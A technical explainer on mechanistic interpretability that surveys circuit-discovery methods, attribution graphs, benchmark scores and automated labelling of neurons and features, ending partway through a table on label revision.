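# Can automated systems name and validate neural network circuits without human review?

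## What a circuit is, and what naming and validating one involves

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but training adjusts the network's millions or billions of numerical weights, producing mechanisms that the developers didn't design. To find these mechanisms, researchers pick a behaviour, search for the parts that produce it, describe in words what each part does, and then interfere with the parts to test the description. A circuit is the set of parts that produces one behaviour, together with the connections between them.

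Until recently, people did most of this by hand. Language models now do much of it, which raises the question of whether a person still needs to review the results.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. For the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a competent model gives "Austin" a high probability. A program produces longer answers by repeating this step, each time appending the chosen token to the text and running the model again. Circuit research mostly concerns a single step, with one prompt and the one token that follows it.

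Almost all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, the model maintains a long vector of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score (a logit) for each possible next token, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, a part in an early layer can directly affect a part many layers later.

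The layers come in two types, attention and MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention layers move information between token positions. Each contains several attention heads. For a given position, a head computes how much weight to put on every position up to that point, then copies information over in those proportions. In the Dallas prompt, some head has to bring information about "Dallas" forward to "is", because the prediction happens there. MLP layers work within one position at a time and consist of neurons, usually thousands per layer. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. The larger the activation, the more strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern of numbers back into the stream.

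### From neurons to features

Describing such a network by listing what each neuron responds to mostly fails, because neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

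Researchers get around this by training a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations at some point in the model. It rewrites those activations as a sum of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. Each feature is a direction in the space of activations, and many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a place or a grammatical role.

A circuit describes how one state of a model leads to the next, which a sparse autoencoder doesn't show because it describes a single state. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda point out that a typical autoencoder feature combines extremely many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing how one feature influences another through an MLP layer yields circuits too large to handle. They instead use a transcoder, which approximates the MLP layer itself. It takes the layer's input x, computes feature activations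 a = f(W_enc x), where f is a nonlinear function that sets small values to zero, and outputs ŷ = W_dec a. Training brings ŷ close to the real layer's output y, while a penalty keeps most entries of a at zero. The transcoder is therefore wider than the original layer, but few of its units are active at once. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer variant. A feature there takes its input from the residual stream at a single layer, but it helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

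The substitution is lossy. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a small 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only 50% of test prompts. They had restricted the test to prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. To trace a prompt, they add correction terms, called error nodes, which make up the difference exactly but which nobody can interpret. A feature can also respond to unrelated concepts. For example, one that they grouped under "Michael Jordan" activates more strongly on the word "synergy".

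### The Dallas circuit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses the Dallas prompt to introduce its method for finding circuits. The paper studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes the prompt correctly, but it could do so in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence in training and gone straight to the answer. We can't tell which from the prompt and the output alone.

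They computed an attribution graph, whose nodes are the features active on this one prompt, the input tokens, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. Each weighted edge estimates how much one node contributes to another (the first node's activation times the strength of the connection). Even after pruning removes the weak nodes and edges, such a graph often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. So the researchers grouped nodes that seemed to do the same job into supernodes, with names such as "Dallas", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". In the simplified graph, "Dallas" promotes "Texas", "capital" promotes "say a capital", and both "Texas" and "say a capital" promote "say Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so on this prompt the model takes the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

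In a joint review, Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode describe the same mixture in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. They also note that an attribution graph traces only one run, which limits its use for naming a circuit in general terms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it does not directly show how the model adds any two numbers.

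Circuits can have coarser parts than features. Much earlier work uses whole attention heads and MLP layers as the components. Its standard example is a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Coarse components are fewer, and they belong to the model itself rather than to a replacement network. But a whole head or layer does many unrelated things across different texts, so any description of it holds only for the task being studied.

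### Five jobs

Going from a behaviour to an accepted explanation takes five kinds of work. On the Dallas prompt they come out as follows.

1. Locate the components: find out which of the many active ones make a difference to "Austin".
2. Label each one: read the texts on which it activates and the tokens it promotes, and write a description such as "Texas" or "say a capital".
3. Group the components that do the same job here, so that a handful of Texas-related features becomes one supernode.
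4. Test the account: change components in the running model and compare what happens with what the labels predict.
5. Decide whether to accept the account, revise it or drop it.

Labelling and grouping depend on each other. One of the features in the Texas group activates on text about law and government in Texas. "Texas law" would be a fair label for it across all text, but the law part plays no role in getting from Dallas to Austin. In a prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All that matters about them in that circuit is that the word starts with D. The right name for a component therefore depends on whether the name should describe what the component does everywhere or its role in one circuit.

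Researchers began automating the five jobs at different times. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) observe that algorithms increasingly locate circuits, while people still do most of the explaining.

### Three ways to intervene

The fourth job relies on three interventions. Researchers can apply each of them to a neuron, a head, a feature or a whole supernode.

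| Intervention | What the researcher does | On the Dallas prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation patching | Replaces a component's activation with its value from a run on another prompt | Copy one attention head's output from a run with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas"; if "Sacramento" gains on "Austin", the head carries information about the place |
| Ablation | Removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average value | Switch off the "Texas" features; "Austin" should become less likely |
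| Steering | Scales a component's activation up or down | Double the "Texas" features; "Austin" should become more likely |

The boundaries between types of intervention are loose. Multiplying an activation by zero is an ablation, and researchers often steer further by multiplying it by a negative number. They also combine interventions. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" features they had found with the Oakland prompt, and the model output "Sacramento".

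A good test predicts what will stay the same as well as what will change. If the Dallas diagram is right, suppressing "Dallas" should weaken "Texas" and leave "say a capital" mostly unchanged, while suppressing "capital" should weaken "say a capital" and leave "Texas" mostly unchanged. Both predictions held. Damaging a network tends to make its output worse whatever the damaged part was for, so a drop in the probability of "Austin" is weak evidence for any particular label. Weakening one branch while the other stays intact is stronger evidence because it is less likely to happen by accident.

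### How much of the work a machine does

Systems that automate this work differ in who chooses the experiments. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from fixed one-shot workflows to fully autonomous agents.

In a one-shot system, a language model reads a fixed set of results once and writes an explanation. Most automatic labelling works this way. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a version that runs on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The labelling model receives the tokens that most activate a feature, the tokens that immediately follow them, and the tokens the feature promotes. It returns a label of a word or two, such as "cities" or "say 8". Lin acknowledges that automatic labels are often wrong.

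A fixed pipeline runs several such steps in an order people set beforehand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) have GPT-5 mini follow the same steps for every graph. It describes every feature, sorts the 50 most influential ones into supernodes, assigns the rest in batches of 50, and then merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones in a final pass.

An interpretability agent chooses its own experiments. The one that Haklay and colleagues built on Claude Opus 4.1 studies one component at a time. In each round, it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses to explain them, and requests the next experiments, which can include new prompts it has written. It commits to a final hypothesis after an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls. HYVE, an agent built by Khan and colleagues, runs a similar loop and writes its own Python code for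 the experiments.

### What hand annotation costs

The main argument for automation is the time the work takes by hand. Patel and colleagues estimate that fully annotating one attribution graph takes a researcher one to two hours. They take the figure from Lindsey and colleagues, who say more narrowly that when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear to a trained eye within one to two hours, and that validation can take longer. Anthropic's summary of the research gives "a few hours of human effort" for prompts of only tens of words. These are practitioners' estimates, apparently not timed measurements, but they agree on the order of magnitude. They also leave out failed attempts. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the hours per useful finding must be higher.

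Neuronpedia generates a graph in seconds, and its users had made more than 7,000 by the time of the joint review. Annotating those by hand would take roughly 7,000 to 14,000 hours. The pipeline of Patel and colleagues costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for a dense one. It produces only labelled groups, whereas a researcher annotating by hand also gains a view of the mechanism. Even so, the difference in cost is large enough that much worse output could still be worth having, provided somebody can tell when it is wrong.

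### "Validated" and "without human review"

A label counts as validated here when it has passed a test that it could have failed. "Texas" is a plausible name for a feature that activates on text about Texas, but it remains untested until someone uses it to make a prediction and checks that prediction against the model.

A test can validate a label only if the label could have failed it. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groupings before they measured any effects of intervention, so they could not adjust the names to fit the outcome. Before HYVE runs a validation experiment, it has to write down which result would support its hypothesis and which would refute it. Some apparent tests do not meet this condition. Lindsey and colleagues warn that, with their patching method, certain effects match the graph by construction. A label that passes a real test may still be false and fail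 the next one, and confidence in a validated label should depend on how hard the tests were.

"Without human review" means that no person checks the individual label, test or conclusion before it is accepted. People still wrote the prompts, supplied the tools and chose the model, and for HYVE they also hand-annotated the benchmark used to evaluate it. This work doesn't count as review here because it happens once, in advance, and cannot catch a mistake about a particular component. Many working systems have human review for only some of their outputs. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia text, a second language model rated the annotated graphs for interest and selected ten for people to read. The other 990 were set aside based on the model's ratings alone.

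## Finding the components that matter

To search a model for a circuit automatically, researchers first treat the model as a graph. The nodes are its parts, usually attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge runs from each part to every later part that reads its output. Because the parts share a residual stream, nearly every part connects to every later one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. The circuit for one behaviour should contain only a small fraction of these edges.

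Researchers also have to define a task, which consists of a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour, a contrasting prompt for each, and a metric for how strongly the model shows the behaviour. In the Greater-Than task, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and any number above 41 is a sensible continuation. The contrasting prompt changes 1741 to 1701, so that lower numbers become acceptable too. The metric is the total probability of 42 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 41.

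### Pruning edge by edge

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search researchers had been doing by hand.

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompts and store all the activations.
2. Start with the complete graph and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At the current node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with the stored activation from the contrasting prompt.
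4. Measure how far the next-token probabilities now are from the full model's. If cutting this edge adds less than a threshold τ to the distance, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move to the next node.

ACDC measures distance, D, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If G is the full model and H is the graph that remains so far, ACDC deletes edge e when D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) is below the threshold τ.

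On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had found all 68. ACDC tests each edge with its earlier deletions still in place, so the order of the tests can matter, and it changed the result in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments. The larger problem is the amount of compute required, because every edge needs its own run of the model over the prompts, and bigger models have more edges and slower runs.

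### Replacing patching runs with gradients

Attribution patching estimates the result of each patch without performing it. The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the rate at which the output changes as that activation changes, and a single backward pass through the network computes this for every activation at once. Multiplying the gradient by the size of the change that a patch would make gives an estimate of the patch's effect. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to all the edges of a model, which gives edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from u to v,

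score(u→v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v),

where zᵤ is the output of u on the original prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the contrasting prompt, and L is the metric with its sign flipped. Two forward passes and one backward pass score every edge.

The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two activation values, but often it doesn't. A component may already have had its full effect, so that a small change in its activation barely affects the output while removing it changes the output a lot. The gradient is then close to zero, and EAP ranks the component as unimportant. Hanna and colleagues' fix, EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings. Five points were enough in practice, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP, however many edges the model has.

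To compare the two methods, Hanna and colleagues needed a measure of circuit quality. Earlier work had mostly counted how many components a circuit shared with one that people had found by hand. They used faithfulness instead: keep the circuit, patch everything outside it, and see how much of the behaviour survives. With m for the metric, M for the full model, C for the circuit and ∅ for the model with everything patched,

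faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Suppose the full model's logit for "Mary" is 3.0 higher than its logit for "John", the fully patched model's two logits are equal, and the circuit alone gives a difference of 2.4. The circuit's faithfulness is then 2.4/3.0, or 0.8. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because patching may remove components that reduce the difference.

EAP-IG did as well as EAP or better on all six tasks tested in GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP layer, on which much else depends. But on the sentences about Mary and John, a task known as indirect object identification (IOI), both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching scores passed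 0.8. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits, which take less compute to find, recovered 2–15% of the original accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79–99%.

Exact patching can also underrate components when it scores them one at a time, because others may compensate. In the IOI task, GPT-2 small has heads that copy the right name to the output and backup heads that take over if those fail. When the main heads are patched, the backups compensate, so the main heads look dispensable. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.14 for the main heads and 0.74 for the backups. When they held later components at their normal values to prevent them from compensating, the effects were 1.16 and 0.60. Their search method, JuntaLearner, therefore scores sets of heads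 together. With one fixed configuration per model, it only about matched exact single-head patching on average across 15 combinations of model and task. Its clearer advantage was speed on the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, where it took at most 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for exact patching.

### The attribution score

The methods so far average over many prompts. An attribution graph, like the one for the Dallas prompt, traces a single run. It also deals with the unreliability of gradients differently, by using a replacement model, which is a version of the model altered so that its output on that prompt is close to a linear function of the components. One example is the transcoder version, with error nodes, that Ameisen and colleagues use.

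Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, leave the MLP neurons as they are and train nothing. They run the model normally, then treat several quantities as constants when they compute gradients: the attention weights, the divisor in each normalisation step, and the part of each neuron's activation function that acts as a gate. They also halve the gradient wherever two signals multiply each other, which keeps the total attribution the same from layer to layer. The method is called RelP, and it needs one backward pass. A neuron's score is its activation times the gradient of the target:

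score(v) = activation of v × ∂m/∂v.

If the target were exactly linear in the neuron, setting the neuron to zero would lower the target by an amount equal to the score. For the Dallas prompt, Arora, Wu and colleagues use the sum of the five highest logits as the target, and they keep a neuron if its score is at least 0.005 times that sum. If the five logits added up to 80, for example, the cut-off would be 0.4.

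| Neuron | Activation | Gradient of the target | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Keep |
| B | 6.0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | Drop |
| C | 2.0 | −0.6 | −1.2 | Drop |

Neuron B is the most active of the three, but the target barely depends on it. Halving the threshold would lower the cut-off to 0.2 and include B. Neuron C has a large effect in the wrong direction, so the rule drops it, though a rule based on the absolute size of the effect would keep it.

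Edge scores are calculated the same way, with a later neuron as the target. Suppose an earlier neuron has an activation of 2.0, and A's activation changes by 0.75 for each unit of change in the earlier neuron's. The earlier neuron then contributes 1.5 of A's activation of 3.0, so the edge between them gets half of A's score, or 0.75.

On subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons chosen this way was nearly perfectly faithful and as compact as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Much of the improvement over earlier neuron circuits came from using activations inside the MLP layer instead of the layer's outputs, which previous comparisons had used. Circuits of these activations were about 100 times smaller. Neuron circuits also need no error nodes, but that doesn't show that each neuron has a single function that a label could describe.

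### Scores on a shared benchmark

Faithfulness depends on circuit size, since a circuit that contains the whole model scores exactly 1. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, therefore measure it at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four open models of up to 8 billion parameters. It has two summary scores:

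- CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better.
- CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is the area between the curve and the line at 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that the circuit matches the model at every size.

EAP-IG did best overall in the 2025 baseline tables, which don't include ACDC. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 on arithmetic to 0.22 on the harder science questions, while random circuits scored around 0.7. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition later that year in which averaging the scores of several methods raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. CMD stayed at 0.03, which left little room for improvement.

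Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, introduce MAttr, a method that learns to rank components through training. At each step, MAttr picks a random circuit size, patches everything outside the top-ranked components, and adjusts the ranking to improve the output. In September 2026 they reported first place on the MIB leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1. At 5.6, the circuits prefer the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. A high CPR is therefore useful for finding components that help with the task, but circuits that score this far above 1 don't describe how the model behaves.

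Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that nothing limits how far faithfulness can rise above 1, and that large circuits dominate the area. A month later, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the released MAttr circuits with JuntaLearner's on MIB's public test data. MAttr scored higher on CPR, mostly because its faithfulness overshot 1. On 1 − CMD, summed over twelve combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and MAttr 1.0. MAttr's average CMD was therefore about 0.92, which is worse than the random circuits in the 2025 tables, though those used a different test set. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but MAttr's own leaderboard score also shows the overshoot.

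*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises CMD for penalising a method when it correctly finds components that work against the right answer, because including them lowers faithfulness.

A known correct circuit would settle such disputes, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that there is no established way to get one for a real transformer. Researchers can only train artificial models to implement a circuit they have chosen. MIB includes one such model and measures how reliably a method ranks the true edges above the others, where 1 is perfect. The best baseline, a variant of EAP-IG, reached 0.81. Exact edge patching got 0.28, below the 0.44 from scoring edges at random, even though its CMD for IOI in GPT-2 small was an excellent 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran exact patching on too few examples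 because it is so slow.

### What a person still chooses

Conmy and colleagues divide circuit research into choosing a behaviour with its prompts and metric, choosing the units of analysis, and patching. ACDC automates only the patching. A person still has to make at least five choices, each of which can change the result.

- **The task.** The prompts should isolate one behaviour, but a good score doesn't confirm that they do. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit for sequence completion in GPT-2 that scored below zero on IOI. A circuit found on a half-and-half mixture of the two tasks scored 0.63 on both, with no sign in the score that the prompts had been mixed.
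- **The contrasting prompts.** If the contrasting IOI prompt swaps in a random name, Mueller and colleagues point out, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one. *CircuitKIT* (2026) calls building good pairs the practical bottleneck that has kept circuit discovery mostly to a few standard tasks. RelP can do without pairs by comparing each activation with zero.
- **The output metric.** ACDC recovered the known IOI circuit less well when Conmy and colleagues used the difference between two logits instead of KL divergence.
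- **The threshold.** It sets the size of the circuit, and no value is correct in itself.
- **The unit of analysis.** Heads, neurons, features and edges give different circuits. In MIB, circuits made of whole nodes do poorly because each node brings all its outgoing edges with it.

Researchers also have to choose how to patch. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, list six aspects of this choice, including the replacement value and the token positions. No two published studies in their comparison made the same choice on all six.

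In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe a case where two of these choices interact. A small transformer with four attention layers has to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. They took ACDC circuits at two thresholds and measured the faithfulness of each with three kinds of replacement value.

| Threshold τ | Edges kept | Average activations | Activations from a contrasting prompt | Learned constants |
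| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 129 | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| 0.02 | 52 | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |

Raising the threshold removes more than half the edges. When tested with average activations, the smaller circuit looks almost perfect and the larger one mediocre. With activations from a contrasting prompt, the larger one looks better. Either test alone would have given no reason to doubt its result. An automated system can try all the combinations, but which one it should prefer depends on what the circuit is for.

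### Why a faithful circuit is still unexplained

The faithfulness score does not depend on how researchers describe a circuit's components. The 68 edges of the Greater-Than circuit get the same score whether a researcher describes the late MLP layers as raising the probability of later years or as doing something else. People worked out those roles separately, by studying what each part responded to and which outputs it promoted. Conmy and colleagues leave this interpretation to the researcher.

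A component's presence in a circuit also doesn't show that its function is specific to the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched each circuit and measured the damage to both its own task and other tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the heads found by one version of EAP-IG disrupted the intended task about as much as removing those found by the best methods on four of five tasks. On three tasks, though, the average damage to other tasks was greater. The same heads kept coming up for different tasks, so a name such as "subject–verb agreement head" would have been wrong for many of them.

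A faithful circuit can also omit important components. The hand-built IOI circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 with average activations, yet Zhang and colleagues found that it reproduces only 15.2% of GPT-2 small's wrong answers. Automatically found circuits reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7%. On new prompts, restoring a selection of omitted heads at particular token positions raised the share of wrong answers the hand-built circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. The original circuit explained the model's correct answers well but left out much of what produces its mistakes. Other circuits may also pass the same tests, so a high score is weaker evidence for any one of them.

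On the Dallas prompt, people still had to interpret the neurons after the automatic search. Arora, Wu and colleagues excluded 12 neurons by hand, and their procedure then used attribution scores to select 257 others in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They read machine-written descriptions of these 257, picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six groups much like the ones Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their choice of 23 therefore depended on whether the descriptions were accurate.

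## Writing a label for one neuron or feature

Arora and colleagues relied on machine-written descriptions for the Dallas circuit. The kind of procedure that produces these descriptions has changed little since 2023. An explainer takes passages that activate a component and describes what they have in common.

### From activating text to a label

1. Run the model over a large sample of text and record the component's activation at every token.
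2. Pick the passages with the highest activations and mark how strongly the component responded to each token in them.
3. In many versions, also list the output tokens that the component promotes and suppresses most.
4. Give this material to an explainer and ask for a label, which can be anything from two words to a sentence.

On Neuronpedia, for example, GPT-4o mini labeled one sparse autoencoder feature in Llama 3.1 8B "terms related to poles and pole-like structures". The feature's page draws on 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. If a feature mainly responds to something too rare to appear in a sample of that size, its best examples will be missing.

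Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. GPT-4 saw each passage as a list of tokens, each paired with the neuron's activation as a whole number from 0 to 10. They scored each label by how well a simulator could use it to predict the neuron's activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues extended the approach to sparse autoencoder features in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025).

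Labelling on that scale is affordable because each label takes one call to the explainer. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) measured a cost of $0.0002 per feature with GPT-4o mini. A million labels would cost about $200 at that price, not counting the compute to collect the activations.

### Common errors

An explainer given only passages that activate a component has no evidence of where the component stops activating, so it tends to write labels that are too broad. In one of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's examples, the automatic label for a feature did not mention Spanish. After further tests, their system narrowed the label to "Spanish verb forms expressing desire".

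A label can also be too narrow, because the procedure shows the explainer only the strongest activations. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) describes a neuron that responds most strongly to the Titanic. It responds more weakly to stories of other voyages, and to steam engines and other technology of the period. The label "the Titanic" would describe only the strongest examples well. Paulo and colleagues found that when the explainer was shown examples from the whole range of activations, its labels covered more varied text but sometimes fitted the strongest examples less well.

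The importance of weaker activations depends on what the label is for. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on every forward pass of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. So a label that covers only strong activations misses little of what affects the model's overall performance. In a circuit for one prompt, though, a weakly active neuron can get a high attribution score if the output is sensitive enough to it. A label written from the neuron's top examples may then be irrelevant to that prompt.

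Sometimes the examples do have something in common, but the explainer can't detect it. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes Cammarata on a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words. An explainer that doesn't decode them will either call the neuron polysemantic or leave the strange examples out of the label.

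The Titanic neuron also illustrates a different kind of error. Cammarata's tool reported that the neuron had several unrelated jobs, but a closer look showed that many of these were cases where "boat" came next. The tool missed this because it used only the text before each activation.

### Labels based on output

A neuron with activation a and fixed output vector w adds a·w to the residual stream. To see which tokens this favours, researchers can multiply w by the model's unembedding matrix W_U, which turns the final residual stream into logits. The product W_U w has one number for each token in the vocabulary. When its activation is positive, the neuron promotes the tokens with the highest numbers. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds a positive multiple of −w, so it promotes the tokens with the lowest numbers instead.

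In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues generate labels from lists like this one. Their other method amplifies the feature in the running model and records which tokens become more likely. Both kinds of label captured a feature's effect on the output better than labels based on activating text. Labels that combined activating text with output effects did best overall at predicting both when a feature activates and what it does.

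*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example of the difference. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John". The automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention John, so it would not help explain why the model answered "John".

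Reading tokens directly from w works best near the end of the network. An earlier component may affect the output mainly by activating later components, in which case the tokens it promotes directly may be poor evidence of its role. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes the method more reasonable for earlier neurons.

Amplifying the component avoids this problem because the later layers then respond as they normally would. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando amplified a feature in the first layer of Gemma-2-2B that they had interpreted as Spanish or Hispanic language and culture. The model normally continued "Hello, my name is" with "Michael" and a place at the University of Iowa, but with the feature amplified it continued with "Carlos" and the University of Costa Rica. Amplification also made the chat version of the model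 recommend "España" instead of Italy as a country for a holiday. These are a few selected prompts, but they support a claim about the feature's effect on output, which passages that activate the feature cannot do alone.

### Revising a label by experiment

The procedures so far end once the explainer has written a label. InterpAgent, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system, treats the first label as a hypothesis. For each candidate label, a language model writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 matched controls that shouldn't. InterpAgent runs all 24 through the model under study and records the feature's activations. It scores the label on seven metrics and revises it to address the weakest results. After several rounds, it ranks all the candidates on each metric and picks the one with the best average rank. If two labels with different meanings do about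 equally well, it flags the feature as polysemantic and reports both.

The matched controls provide evidence that the standard procedure lacks. If a feature activates on a French message about a broken printer but not on the same message in English, "printer problems" can't be the whole label.

One of Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's case studies is a feature of this kind in Gemma 2. GPT-4o mini's original label was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. It missed informal French, which is the main thing that activates the feature. All four revisions mention French. In the table, detection F1 measures how well a language model can use the label to pick out activating passages, and a perfect score is 1. Cohen's d is the difference between the feature's average activations on the two sets of prompts, divided by the pooled standard deviation.

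| Label (shortened) | Detection F1 | Cohen's d | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original: knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology and troubleshooting | 0.89 | 0.00 | 4.07 |
| Revision 1: French colloquial expressions in informal discussions of technology and troubleshooting | 1.00 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Revision 2: informal French in contexts of technology, troubleshooting and online communication | 1.00 | 2.53 | 1.92 |
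| Revision 3: informal French syntax and colloquial phrases about technology and troubleshooting | 1.00 | −0.72 | 3.50 |
| Revision 4: informal French syntax and colloquial expressions in technology-related discussions | 1.00 | 1.39 | 3.21 |

The original label clearly fails on d because prompts that fit it activated the feature no more than the controls did. Yet its detection score was 0.89, which means one mistake on a test of five activating and five other passages. A user who saw only that score would have had little reason to doubt the label.

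The scores for the revisions are noisy. Revisions 3 and 4 mean almost the same thing, but one has a d of 1.39 and the other has a d of −0.72. The negative score means that the controls activated the feature more than the supposed matches did. The scores probably differ because the language model wrote different test prompts for each label, and 24 prompts are too few to average out the differences. All the revisions also keep the original label's reference to technology. Testing whether it belongs there would require comparing informal French about computers with informal French about another topic, such as cooking, and the scores don't separate the two.

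In their main experiment, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared the one-shot label with up to four revisions on each feature. A revision ranked first for about 64% of features with GPT-4o mini as the explainer, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. However, they tested Claude on only 60 features. They conclude that revision improves labels and that stronger explainers gain more from it.

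These win rates are weaker evidence than they appear. With one original and four revisions to choose from, a random ranking would put a revision first 80% of the time. For Claude, that would be 48 of the 60 features, and the actual number was 50. In the breakdown by round, some of the results are close to an even split.

| Explainer and layer | One-shot label | Revision 1 | Revision 2 | Revision 3 | Revision 4 | Features |
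| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 21.7% | 21.7% | 23.3% | 60 |
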